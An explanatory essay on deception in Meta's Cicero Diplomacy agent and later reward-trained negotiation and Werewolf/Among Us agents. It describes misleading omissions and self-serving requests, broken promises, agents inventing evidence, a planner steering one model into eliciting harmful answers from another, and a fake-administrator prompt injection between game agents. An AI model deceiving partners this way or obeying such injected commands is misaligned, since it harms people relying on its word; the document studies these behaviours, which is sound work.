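According to an argument made in online discussions, Cicero could mislead people even if every part worked as intended. Suppose Cicero plans to take Belgium from France and Norway from Russia. One module decides whether to write at all by imitating people, who often go quiet before an attack. Another module chooses the subject, also by imitation, so Cicero talks to France about Norway and to Russia about Belgium. If the dialogue model tells France about the attack on Belgium anyway, a filter rejects the message. Everything Cicero sends is true and nobody has trained any module to lie, but neither France nor Russia gets a warning.

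Some details of this argument are wrong. Cicero's dialogue model receives all the orders in the intent and selects which to mention, so no separate module chooses the subject. The effect is still much the same. In the published example described earlier, Cicero asked Russia about Norway and left out its planned move to the Barents Sea.

The scheduler contributes less than the argument implies. It doesn't receive Cicero's plan, so it can imitate the silence before an attack only when the board or the conversation suggests that an attack is coming. In the first two game years, Cicero also tries to write to every other player each turn. The value filter has a limited effect too, since it seldom applies and removes only the worst drafts.

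But the argument leaves out Cicero's choice of what to propose to the recipient, which may be the most important part. If Cicero is playing England and plans to take Belgium, the French move that helps it most may be for the French army to leave Belgium. The dialogue model might then write, "Could you move to Burgundy to keep Germany out?" The request contains nothing false about England's orders, but Cicero has chosen it because the move would make the attack more likely to succeed.

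Brown and colleagues write that the intent-correspondence filter reinforces the partner's perception that Cicero will take its intended action, while the other filter influences the partner to act in Cicero's favour. With an ally, the same messages usually serve both aims. Before an attack, the aims conflict, but a question about Burgundy can pass both filters.

Cicero's modules can together keep a victim unprepared even though no one trained them to lie. This explains its silence, omissions and self-serving requests, but not its promise to support England in the North Sea. That promise would have required a real change of plan, an out-of-date plan or a mistake.

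### Chosen examples and systematic counts

The transcripts prove that Cicero misled people, but not how often. Frequency matters because Park and colleagues' definition requires deception to be systematic. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, Park, Goldstein and colleagues say that the game data show Cicero had learned to "systematically deceive other players" and that Meta's claims of honesty are false. They don't report how many messages they checked or how often human players did the same things in the same games.

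Their examples also come only from conversations that players gave Brown and colleagues permission to publish, and these may not be typical of the league. In these transcripts, a dramatic betrayal is much easier to notice than a promise that Cicero kept. The North Sea case has nevertheless become a standard example, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still presents it as premeditated deception.

Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to compare how often Cicero and human players broke commitments. It flagged fewer than 1% of Cicero's messages to people, about half the rate for messages between people. Even allowing for the program's many errors, this is hard to reconcile with the description of Cicero as "an expert liar".

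However, the count combines lies with changes of plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues treat an unannounced change as deception even without deceptive intent, because the other player may still act on the old promise. If Germany agrees to enter Sweden but goes to Denmark to defend against France, England may waste an order supporting the move to Sweden. Comparing each promise with Cicero's intent when it sent the message would separate lies from changes of plan. The researchers had Cicero's logged intents but used them to measure persuasion.

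The count also leaves out most of what Park and colleagues describe, because it covers only promises to give a specific order. Of their four cases, only the promise to support the North Sea is one. A demilitarized zone is a promise *not* to give certain orders, a non-aggression agreement names no order, and the remark about a girlfriend isn't about the game. Cicero could therefore have a low rate of broken commitments and still mislead players a good deal in other ways.

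*Should I Trust You?* uses a reward model from Cicero to find proposals where deception is likely. In principle, this could flag a request that helps the sender and harms the recipient, even if the sender breaks no promise.

### Why consistency is not enough

Cicero's messages were trained to imitate people's and conditioned on its true plans, so they mostly matched the orders it planned for the current turn when it wrote them. This lets allies coordinate and makes deliberate false promises unlikely. But a player who relies on a promise needs Cicero to submit those same orders, and the design does little to stop it from changing them after it sends the message.

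The developers could have made Cicero keep its word more often by raising the penalty on moves that don't fit the conversation. In the earlier example, Cicero would break a promise of support if attacking was worth about 1.4 percentage points more. With ten times the penalty, attacking would have to be worth about 14 points more.

The same change would make Cicero easier to exploit. In the example of Russia's false thanks, Cicero would move to Belgium unless Norway was worth at least 6.4 points more, up from 0.6 with the smaller penalty. To keep real promises and ignore invented ones, Cicero would have needed a record of what it had agreed to.

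With such a record, Cicero could also have told players when its plans changed. This would have done it little harm when it had only found a better way to help an ally. But before an attack, an honest correction would have warned the victim, and the developers built the value filter to prevent such warnings.

Another group of researchers avoided this conflict by making agreements binding. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Diplomacy agents negotiate joint plans through a fixed protocol, and once they agree, they can't abandon the agreed moves for a better offer. Agreements in ordinary Diplomacy aren't binding, and Cicero's planner could reconsider every promise until the turn ended.

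## Agents whose wording was trained for reward

Meta did not use reward to train Cicero's dialogue model to choose wording that gets people to agree. Other researchers have used reward to train their agents' wording. In early experiments this often degraded the language, but recent experiments with larger language models have mostly kept it readable. It is less clear whether such training makes an agent better at negotiating with people, because much of the recent evidence comes from games between programs.

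### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Mike Lewis, who later worked on Cicero, and his colleagues had already trained a negotiator's wording for reward in *Deal or No Deal*. In the paper's bargaining task, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole set is worth 10 points to each player. The players chat until they agree, and then each separately records the deal. Both get nothing if the records differ or if they give up without a deal.

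A neural network first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. It then practised against a copy of itself, and training made its messages more likely if they led to an above-average score. To limit how far its language drifted from human usage, the researchers kept the copy fixed and followed every four reward updates with one update on human conversations.

They also tried a method called "rollouts", which leaves the network unchanged. The network writes ten candidate messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the candidate with the best average result. Cicero's value filter is a milder version of this idea because it only drops the worst candidates. The scores in the table count a failed negotiation as zero, except in the last column.

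| Agent | Score against the imitation agent | Score against people | Deals reached with people | Score per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reward training | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Reward training and rollouts | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Reward training raised the agent's average score by 1.7 points against the program it had practised with, but lowered it by 0.4 points against people, because people walked away from the reward-trained agents more often. As Lewis and colleagues write, these agents outperformed imitation in negotiations with people, but only when the negotiations ended in a deal.

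The last two rows come close to comparing one planner with and without reward-trained wording. Both used rollouts, and reward training lowered the score against people from 5.2 to 4.6. But the network that produced the messages also simulated the conversation in the rollouts, so training it changed the planner as well as the wording.

The language itself changed little. Perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, which makes a typical eight-word message about 1.7 times less probable. The way the agents used ordinary sentences was a bigger problem. Those that pursued the score often repeated the same demand in different words. This worked on the imitation agent, but people often chose to get no points rather than give in. The agent that used both methods also tended to write "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which annoyed its human partners. In the training conversations, "I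 agree" often came near the end and was seldom followed by more bargaining, so a simulated partner was likely to accept whatever came next. Russia's false thanks misled Cicero's imitation network in much the same way.

Some agents pretended to want a worthless item so they could later "concede" it. Nobody had programmed this trick, and it didn't require changing the meaning of any word.

### Rewarding the words or the offers

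*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested whether reward does less damage when it affects only an agent's offers. The researchers collected 6,682 conversations in which people haggled over goods advertised on Craigslist, a classified-ads website. The buyer and seller both saw the listing price, and the buyer also had a private target price.

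One agent wrote its messages word by word. The other first chose a dialogue act, a short code for a step in the negotiation such as propose(price=150). It then looked up a human sentence that had expressed the same kind of act in a similar conversation and filled in the price. Both agents began by imitating people and then practised for 5,000 conversations against a fixed partner. Training for reward changed the first agent's wording, but in the second agent it changed only which acts the agent chose.

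The researchers trained separate versions of the agent to get a good price, to reach a fair deal or to keep the conversation going. They repeated the experiment with the books, hats and balls. People who had chatted with an agent then rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how far it had shown reasonable human behaviour.

| Training | Craigslist, words | Craigslist, acts | Books, hats and balls, words | Books, hats and balls, acts |
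|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Reward for own gain | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Reward for fairness | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Reward for length | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Human partners scored 4.3 and 4.6 on the two tasks. On Craigslist, the word-by-word agents learned to repeat a few stock sentences. The three most frequent sentences made up 81.6% of the messages from the version trained for its own gain, and 100% of those from the other two versions. The first version nearly always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price.

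This is far worse than what Lewis and colleagues had seen, perhaps partly because He and colleagues left out the regular updates on human conversations when they used the earlier team's program for the books, hats and balls. The comparison therefore shows what reward does to wording without those updates, and less about what it does when developers try to keep the wording close to human text. The act-based agent also had an easier task than Cicero, because it reused human sentences instead of writing new ones.

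Rewarding an agent for its acts instead of its words also produced a poor negotiator. After training for its own gain, the act-based agent refused to change its price, and only 22% of its Craigslist negotiations ended in a deal, down from 84% with imitation alone. Its practice partner usually gave in after a few refusals, but people became annoyed. When the researchers replaced the learned prices with a rule that split the difference, 75% of negotiations succeeded. Cicero's planner also risked learning from unrealistic partners, which is one reason it penalized unusual moves.

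### How reward can reverse what a word means

A private code in correct English is harder to spot than an agent repeating itself. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) explains how such a code can arise. Jacob and Lewis also worked on Cicero.

They start with a very simple game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor sees only the message and pushes a button. Each shape has one correct button, and both players score if the executor pushes it. Let *I* be the probability that the instructor sends the correct message in plain English, and *E* the probability that the executor does what the message says. Reward training then changes the two probabilities at these rates:

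rate of change of *I* = *E* − 1/2

rate of change of *E* = *I* − 1/2.

Suppose the executor follows the English meaning 60% of the time (*E* = 0.6) and the instructor chooses the correct message 30% of the time (*I* = 0.3). The instructor improves at a rate of 0.1, while the executor moves away from English at a rate of 0.2. The executor falls below one half before the instructor rises above it, so the instructor then gets worse too. They end up with a perfect score but reversed meanings, so that "push red" makes the executor push blue. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever *I* + *E* starts below 1.

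To fix this, they add a second instructor, who uses the same executor in a version of the game where the correct buttons are swapped. If both instructors start with the same habits, their effects on the executor cancel out at first. Each instructor then adapts to what the executor already does. The English meanings survive if the executor initially follows English more than half the time. The proof covers only these one-parameter agents.

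The researchers then tried the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor gives commands and an executor controls an army. The instructor chose from the 500 commands people had used most often, so it could not write bad English, and only the meaning of the commands could drift. Agents that only imitated people won 30.3% of games against simple programs. Reward training raised this to 65.7%, and sharing one executor among instructors for three versions of the rules raised it to 76.5%.

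Reward training changed the meanings of some commands. Spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen, so an executor often benefited from building spearmen when told to build swordsmen. For each type of unit named in a command, the researchers estimated the probability that the executor would build a different one. These probabilities added up to 2.98 after ordinary reward training and 1.98 after training on several versions.

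When the trained executors worked with an instructor that had only imitated people, their win rates fell to 48.4% and 60.7%, perhaps partly because this instructor had a weaker strategy. Both results were still well above 30.3%, so the executors had become better players while continuing to understand most human commands. A similar shift in meaning could do more harm in Diplomacy, where support for the wrong region achieves nothing.

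### Accusations in Among Us

Much of the later work uses social deduction games, in which some players have secret roles and the others try to identify them by talking. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sarkar, Xia and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to play a version of Among Us in which four crewmates complete tasks while one imposter tries to kill them. When somebody finds a body, the players discuss who did it and vote to remove a suspect.

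The researchers object to Cicero's design partly because it needs many human conversations, while their own crewmates learned without any human games. They also object that Cicero's intents keep reinforcement learning from controlling the messages directly. They argue this may limit how good the messages can become.

Crewmates received a reward for winning, but a win reveals little about which message helped. Sarkar and colleagues therefore also rewarded each message by

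*B*(after the message) − *B*(before the message),

where *B* is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true imposter. If three crewmates assign 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before an accusation and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 after it, the accusation earns 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7. Cicero's value filter also judges a message by its effect on the reader, but here the result changes the model that writes the messages. A separate supervised loss taught the crewmates to identify the imposter from what they had seen and heard.

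With both additions, the crewmates won about twice as often as crewmates trained only on the ordinary game rewards. Most of the gain came from learning to identify the imposter, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. After several rounds of training against imposters that adapted to them, the crewmates won between 51% and 56% of games.

Keeping the discussions in English took several safeguards:

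- A KL penalty kept the model close to its original language. When the penalty was too small, the model wrote random tokens after a few rounds of training.
- One crewmate did not receive the reward training. When all of them learned together, they sometimes agreed on silence and voted out the only player who spoke, which was the imposter.
- An extra loss made the model keep predicting descriptions of the game. Without it, the model wrote the tokens for game actions in the middle of discussions.

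Even with these safeguards, crewmates sometimes invented evidence to convince the others. In one published discussion, Player Red says, "I am Player Orange". The researchers suggest that the model's small size may explain some of the unsupported claims. But the reward also encourages them, because crewmates earn it when the others suspect the right player, even if the stated reason is false, and false evidence against a real imposter helps them win. In Diplomacy, a player who discovers an invented claim can hold it against the sender for the rest of the game.

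### Larger models in Werewolf

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who kill villagers at night, and each day everyone debates whom to vote out. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) uses the votes to label speeches as desirable or unacceptable and fine-tunes a language model on the labeled speeches. A werewolf's speech counts as desirable if the others do not vote the werewolf out, and a villager's speech does if nobody votes for them. A villager could therefore earn a good label with a bland speech that helps nobody.

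*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) alternates between learning an abstract strategy and fine-tuning the language model on preferences based on that strategy. The experiments compare the resulting agent with four rivals, including a "Cicero-like" one. Because they compare complete agents, a difference in win rate could come from the strategy as well as the wording.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 4 to 14 billion parameters using different rewards. Results were unstable when they rewarded only winning. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88, where 1 would mean winning every game, but ended near 0.38.

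The Assassin in the game Avalon was an exception. This player can still win at the end by naming an opponent with a secret role, and the model's results as the Assassin improved steadily. But it mostly learned to give short, agreeable replies until it was time to guess, because talking rarely increased its reward.

Models learned to influence others more reliably when the reward measured influence directly. In one experiment, the trained player sided with a hidden werewolf and received a reward when the others voted for an innocent player it had chosen. The rate of such votes rose by 2.1% to 28.7%, depending on the model. The other players were language models that did not change during training, so the trained player could not develop a new code with them. It could still have found arguments that work on these models but not on people.

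In the full-game experiments, the reward combined several results, including how accurately the players identified roles and how well they influenced votes. It also penalised invalid output and illegal disclosure of secrets, but had no term for natural wording. In nine-player Werewolf, the villagers' side went from winning about 10% of training games to at least 95%. It later won between 72% and 96% of games against nine different models playing the werewolves.

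These win rates are less convincing as evidence about language, because one trained model played everyone on the villagers' side. It only had to persuade copies of itself, and changing the opponents doesn't test whether anyone else would understand its messages. A better test would put one trained player among villagers played by other models or by people, much as Jacob and colleagues paired their MiniRTS executors with unfamiliar instructors.

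Zhang and colleagues collected blind ratings of complete games, 89 each for the original and the trained model. On a scale of 1 to 5, strategic correctness rose from 1.21 to 2.38. Human-like play rose from 1.64 to 2.00, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.067). The training at least did not make play seem less human, although a score of 1.64 left little room to fall. The trained players still repeated accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly. The paper describes the raters as invited people, but it also mentions a "scalable evaluator" that overlapped with one of the opposing language models, so some ratings may have come from a program.

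### Whether the wording still needs protection from reward

Stronger base models and KL penalties have weakened one argument for Cicero's design, that training an agent's messages for reward would ruin its language. In 2018, such training could reduce a negotiator's language to three sentences. Later, the Among Us crewmates kept speaking English even though they had no human games to learn from, and the larger Werewolf models became better players without a measured loss of human-likeness.

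The argument about honesty is stronger, because a KL penalty doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true. Suppose Germany plans to attack Burgundy, and a language model that isn't given the plan writes "I will hold in Munich" 40% of the time. If this promise adds 3 percentage points to Germany's score and λ is 0.01, the formula behind piKL multiplies its odds by *e*³, or about 20. Reward training with this penalty would raise the probability of the false promise to about 93%.

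Cicero's intents could make such a penalty much more useful. If a model that receives the true plan makes the false promise only 1% of the time, the same reward raises that rate to about 17%, which is still far too high for an agent meant to be honest. Imitation training alone would have left it at 1%. But the example suggests that developers who want to train wording for reward should calculate the penalty relative to a model that knows the plan.

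Cicero persuaded people less often than human players did in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, perhaps partly because its wording was not trained for reward. The vote-steering results show that reward can teach a language model to influence other programs. But in *Deal or No Deal*, an agent that gained a lot against a simulated partner gained nothing overall against people. Cicero's developers would have had the same difficulty, because their imitation agents cooperated more with anyone who sent them more messages. Reward training against those agents might mainly have taught Cicero to write more often. Given the simulated partners available in 2022, imitation was a sensible way to train the wording.

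A direct test of reward-trained wording would compare two versions of Cicero with the same planner, intents and filters. One would keep the original dialogue model, while the other would use a version also trained with a reward when a recipient makes the proposed move and a KL penalty for departing from the original. People would play against both without knowing which was which.

A test of whether reward training makes Cicero more persuasive could be fairly small. In the 24 games of the 2024 study, Cicero agents made roughly 560 attempts to persuade people, and 10.9% succeeded. If reward training raised this to the 21.1% that people achieved with one another, about 200 attempts per version, or nine similar games, would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting an improvement half as large would take about 700 attempts per version, or 30 games. The real numbers would be somewhat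 higher, since attempts in the same game are not independent. The researchers would also need to track broken promises and whether allies kept cooperating in later turns, because a message that wins support this turn may lose Cicero the alliance.

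## Later agents that separate planning from wording

Cicero's developers could keep reward away from the dialogue model because Diplomacy and its online records gave them four things that most conversations lack:

- A formal notation for plans, such as "A MUN - BUR", that the planner, the training labels and the filters could all use.
- Millions of human messages tied to recorded actions.
- A value function that self-play could train without simulating conversations.
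- A model of how words change a partner's moves, which Cicero had in its imitation network.

Messages from Diplomacy games have become somewhat easier to get since 2022. *Should I Trust You?* thanks Meta for access to more than 40,000 games, and *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* also uses games from webDiplomacy. But few other activities leave records that link each conversation to a complete list of the actions that followed. Later researchers who trained a planner for reward and left the writing model unchanged therefore used general-purpose language models to make up for most of the missing data.

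### Plans for conversations without orders

When an agent haggles or teaches, it mostly has to decide what to do next in the conversation, and no order notation covers that. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the planner a short list of strategies for each task: 11 for buying goods on Craigslist, 8 for supporting somebody in distress and 5 for teaching students to translate English phrases into Italian. Before each message, a small language model called RoBERTa reads the conversation and picks a strategy. The program looks up a plain-English instruction for that strategy, and ChatGPT uses it to write the message. RoBERTa learns first from human conversations labelled with strategies and then from reward, while ChatGPT stays unchanged.

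Cicero's value function took only the board as input, so it could not score a message's tone. Deng and colleagues score the conversation itself. A second copy of ChatGPT plays the seller, the patient or the student. A third answers a multiple-choice question about how close the conversation has come to its goal, and the program averages ten of its answers to get a reward. Each turn that doesn't end the conversation carries a penalty of 0.1. A friendly strategy can therefore earn a reward, but only if it works on ChatGPT.

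A planner that chooses from a menu can only use strategies that somebody thought of in advance. In *Dialogue Action Tokens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) let the planner set 64 numbers instead. They name Cicero among the work that inspired them to separate strategy from language. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, writes the replies. The planner is a small network that takes Llama's internal summary of the conversation and outputs the 64 numbers. A fixed matrix expands these into two artificial tokens, which go in front of the conversation when Llama writes its reply.

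Li and colleagues first trained the network and the matrix so that Llama wrote much as it would have without the extra tokens. They then froze the matrix and trained only the network for reward, using 10,000 short conversations. In these conversations they had added random noise to the 64 numbers so that the network could learn which changes raised the score.

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that words several possible statements before a planner chooses one. Its version of Werewolf has two werewolves and five villagers, two of whom have special powers. A language model sorts what has happened into facts, likely truths and likely lies, and guesses each player's role. It then writes the statements the player could make, and is prompted to make each one differ in strategy from those before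 it. A small network trained in simulated games picks the statement to send, and picks votes and secret night-time actions the same way.

The table compares these designs with Cicero.

| | Cicero | Deng and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the planner chooses | Orders for sender and recipient | One of 5 to 11 strategies | 64 numbers | One of several finished statements |
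| Human conversations used for the planner or writer | Almost 13 million messages | About 5,000 labelled conversations | None beyond Llama's own training | None beyond the language model's own training |
| What estimates success | A network that sees the board | A language model that rates the conversation | A language model that rates the conversation | Simulated games |
| Who stands in for the partner | A network trained on human players | ChatGPT | Llama 2 | Copies of the agent and prompted language models |
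| What checks finished messages | 16 classifiers, two further filters and some rules | Nothing | Nothing | The planner's choice |

### How much a planner can still change the words

In all these systems, as in Cicero, reward affects the words through the planner's choices. A menu makes this effect easy to limit. Choosing among the 11 haggling strategies at random would use each for one eleventh of the messages on average, so always choosing the most favourable one can make a given message at most 11 times as likely as it is under random choice. The KL divergence for one message is therefore at most ln 11, or about 2.4 nats. Similarly, if the Werewolf model writes *N* statements, the planner can make any statement at most *N* times as likely as a random pick would. These limits follow from the designs, but the researchers did not publish them.

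Li and colleagues' system has no such limit, because the planner can output combinations of numbers that never occurred while Llama was learning to copy its own writing. In one test after the copying stage, the system scored 3.24 with the artificial tokens in front of the conversation, but only 1.67 with them in the middle of the input. Llama's frozen weights were the same in both cases, so freezing a model doesn't by itself keep its writing good.

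People also can't interpret the 64 numbers, so nobody can check whether a sentence contradicts them. Cicero's intent-correspondence filter could test the sentence "I will hold in Munich" against a planned attack on Burgundy. Li and colleagues also used their method to steer one language model into getting harmful answers from another over several turns. This often worked, so an agent can pursue a harmful aim while still writing ordinary English.

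These later designs kept Cicero's division between a part that decides and a part that writes. They dropped complete lists of moves, which make little sense where nobody submits orders, and have no equivalent of the 16 classifiers. Newer writing models probably make fewer of the mistakes that the classifiers were meant to catch, and haggling involves no map of 75 regions that a message could contradict. Xu and colleagues also try to prevent mistakes by giving the language model an organised record of the facts before it writes. But none of these studies counted how many messages contradicted the facts, so they don't show that an agent in Diplomacy could do without filters.

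### Gains with simulated partners, and one test with people

Deng and colleagues tested their planner on 188 haggling cases, 130 emotional-support cases and 113 translation exercises. The haggling score is 0 if there is no deal or the buyer pays the seller's target price, and 1 if the buyer gets its own target price.

| Planner for ChatGPT | Haggling: deals | Haggling: score | Emotional support: success | Tutoring: success |
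|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 0.16 | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Imitation only | 66.5% | 0.23 | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| Imitation, then reward | 61.2% | 0.34 | 84.6% | 84.1% |

Reward training raised the haggling score by almost half, although the number of deals fell from 125 to 115. In the negotiations that ended in a deal, the score rose from about 0.34 to 0.55. Deng and colleagues say they expected fewer deals, because a buyer who demands more makes the seller less willing to agree. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, but *Deal or No Deal* found the same pattern in negotiations with people.

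The planner chooses a strategy, but ChatGPT sets the price when it writes the message. When Deng and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with either of two other language models, the agent got better prices but fewer deals. Part of the bargaining strategy therefore remains in the writing model, whereas Cicero's dialogue model received every order from the planner.

The more serious weakness is that ChatGPT was both the partner and the judge in testing as well as in training. Three people also compared the planner's responses from 100 conversations with those of other methods. In haggling, they judged the planner's responses less natural in at most 7% of comparisons and more natural in 9% to 25%, so there is no sign of language drift. But they only read the conversations and didn't have to decide whether to accept an offer.

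Li and colleagues tested their planner on Sotopia, a collection of 450 simulated social situations in which GPT-4 rates the characters on criteria such as reaching their goals, keeping secrets and maintaining relationships. With the planner, Llama 2's average score rose from 3.24 to 3.59 when its partner was another Llama 2, and from 3.25 to 3.73 when its partner was the newer Llama 3. In one negotiation over shared property, the planner turned a dismissive demand for an even split into a more open discussion, and both characters did better.

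GPT-4 scored 3.53 and 3.65 in the same two tests. Li and colleagues' system led by 0.06 and 0.08, well within the margins of error, although they say it surpassed GPT-4. The gains over Llama 2 without a planner are more convincing, especially with the Llama 3 partner, which was not used in training. They also say that conclusions about conversations with people would require further tests.

Xu and colleagues tested their agent with 160 people, who knew which players were AI agents. The agent won 52% of games when it played with six people, the same share as a human player in that position. A language model without the diverse candidates or the trained planner won 42%. These figures come from about 100 games in each role, so the ten-point gap could be partly chance.

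The agent's win rate was 50% with six copies of itself and almost the same with people. This still answers an objection to training in simulated games, which is that the planner practised partly with its own earlier versions, and they could have settled on conventions that only they understood. An agent that depended on such conventions should have done worse with people.

It is harder to tell how much the agent's statements contributed, because the planner also chose its votes and night-time actions. In one published example, the villager with the power to protect a player should protect itself on the first night. The language model alone often protected somebody else, while the trained planner protected itself 94% of the time, an improvement unrelated to wording. When Xu and colleagues let the language model choose among the candidates instead, the agent's win rate fell from 30% to 23%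 as a villager and from 70% to 61% as a werewolf, but that test also changed the moves and statements together.

Xu and colleagues argue that Cicero's fixed set of game actions can't cover the nuances of free conversation. To test this, they built an opponent inspired by Cicero, whose planner chose among 13 preset actions such as "claim to be the Seer". Their own agent did better in a tournament. But the Cicero-like agent was at a disadvantage because it lacked the step that sorts truths from lies, which helps a good deal on its own. Its 13 actions also offered far fewer options than Cicero's intents, which could express a huge number of order combinations.

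### One model for the moves and the messages

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without a separate planner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had unmodified models play the full game, including dialogue, using only written instructions. The same model analyzes the position, writes the messages and submits the orders. It receives no intent from a planner, no filter checks its messages, and its orders don't have to match them.

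Instead, the program around the model helps by listing every legal order, describing the nearest enemies and supply centers for each unit, and keeping a private diary and a record of relations with the other players. If the model gives an invalid answer, the program lets it try again before substituting a default such as a hold.

In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score adds the years a player survives, its supply centers and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 did best, averaging 41.2 points, and the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 did worst, averaging 29.4. If the years count from 1900, as these figures suggest, a player who survives until the games end in 1925 gets 25 points for survival. Gemma's average would then mean four to five centers, slightly more than the three France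 starts with.

The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the orders, a problem Cicero avoided because its planner considered only legal ones. When Duffy and colleagues gave Devstral-Small forcefully worded instructions to attack, it won 9 of 10 games as France instead of 3 of 10. A low score may therefore be due to the instructions as much as the model.

Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o find promises in eight games for each of four models and compare them with the next orders. On average, the models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. These figures are not comparable with the less than 1% that Wongkamjan and colleagues found for Cicero, which is a share of all messages, most of which contain no promise. The GPT-4o judgments are also rough. In a check of 50 messages, judges with different settings agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after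 correcting for chance.

The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand which promises would most limit their freedom. But some of the broken support promises may simply have been mistakes, which could explain part of the gap. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while support requires an exact order, and Duffy and colleagues report that the models rarely gave support orders and often got them wrong.

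Using one model for both jobs also lets other players' messages directly influence its planning. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and had Turkey try to improve relations. In one version, Turkey's messages included a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey. This worked in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for lying. The recipients were all copies of one small model, and success meant a change in their stated attitude to Turkey, not in their orders. Russia exploited a related weakness in Cicero with false thanks, but Cicero's separate planner limited the damage.

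Dialogue may also restrain a strong model. Without dialogue, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2, but with dialogue its lead was only 0.65 points. Duffy and colleagues suspect that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. Their significance tests imply standard errors of roughly 1.3 and 2.4 points for the two leads, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

Duffy and colleagues did not test any of their models against Cicero or people. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) claim in *DipLLM* that their fine-tuned language model surpasses Cicero, but only in Diplomacy without dialogue, so the claim covers only the choice of moves.

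*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics* compares prompted models with people only on how they write. The researchers took 1,000 negotiation phases from human games and had three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, answer the last message in each. Another language model marked each reply for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, giving reasons and apologising. The researchers then compared how often people and models used each tactic per sentence. The largest model came closest to people. A smaller one trained for step-by-step reasoning differed most, mainly in how it discussed moves and passed on information. All three had trouble matching people's use of reassurance and personal thoughts.

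The researchers then trained the models on 18,420 human messages, which brought their style closer to people's. They used only messages from phases in which the player gained supply centers, whereas Cicero's dialogue model learned from both winners and losers. This training is still imitation, but because the examples were chosen by their results, the game's score has a small effect on the wording.

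Daniel Fried worked on both Cicero and this study, which uses no intents, so the prompted model has to generate the proposals as well. The study can't show whether that is enough, because the models played no games and the tactic labels don't depend on whether a message is accurate. "I'll support you into Holland" is labeled as discussing a move even if the player has no unit that could give the support.

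### Using Cicero's value function to warn the listener

*Should I Trust You?* takes one part of Cicero and uses it for the opposite purpose, to protect a player from a deceptive offer. Suppose Germany writes to France, "Take your army from Burgundy to Belgium, and I will hold in Munich." A program first translates the message into the order Germany requests and the order it promises. Cicero's value function then estimates both players' scores in several possible outcomes. From these, the researchers calculate three numbers:

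bait = listener's score if both follow the proposal − listener's score if only the sender does

switch = listener's score if both follow the proposal − listener's score if the sender breaks the promise

edge = sender's score from breaking the promise if the listener follows the proposal − sender's score from the same move if the listener does not.

In an invented example, France expects 18% if it moves to Belgium and Germany holds, 15% if it stays in Burgundy and Germany holds, and 10% if it moves and Germany attacks. The bait, which is France's gain from accepting the offer, is 3 points, and the switch, which is its loss if Germany then betrays it, is 8. If Germany expects 20% from attacking an empty Burgundy and 14% from attacking a defended one, the edge, which is Germany's gain from the deception, is 6.

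Cicero's policy supplies the moves that the two players might otherwise make. A small neural network uses the three numbers and a numerical summary of the message's text to determine whether to flag the message. The researchers trained the network on fewer than 2,000 messages from the human games that Peskov and colleagues had collected, and tested it on 1,000 others. The senders had marked 80 of the test messages as lies.

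The network flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. That is a precision of 95%, although with so few flags the true figure could be as low as about 75%. It missed the other 61 lies, so its recall was 24%. A general language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, received the board, the message and the orders Cicero predicted for the sender. It caught 55% of the lies but flagged almost half of all messages, and 9.5% of its flags were right, compared with the 8% expected from flagging messages at random.

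The researchers had set out to maximise recall, but the system instead gives few warnings, which a player can take seriously. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 proposed no specific orders, so there was nothing for the value function to assess. Correcting the translation errors in the others by hand raised recall only to 30%. The researchers didn't publish results for a version that used the text without the three numbers, so it isn't clear how much of the precision comes from Cicero's value function.

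In the one false alarm, Germany promised Russia not to interfere with a move into Galicia and kept the promise, though it could have gained by breaking it. Bait, switch and edge measure whether the sender would gain by lying, so they are evidence of the sender's motive but not of what the sender has decided to do.

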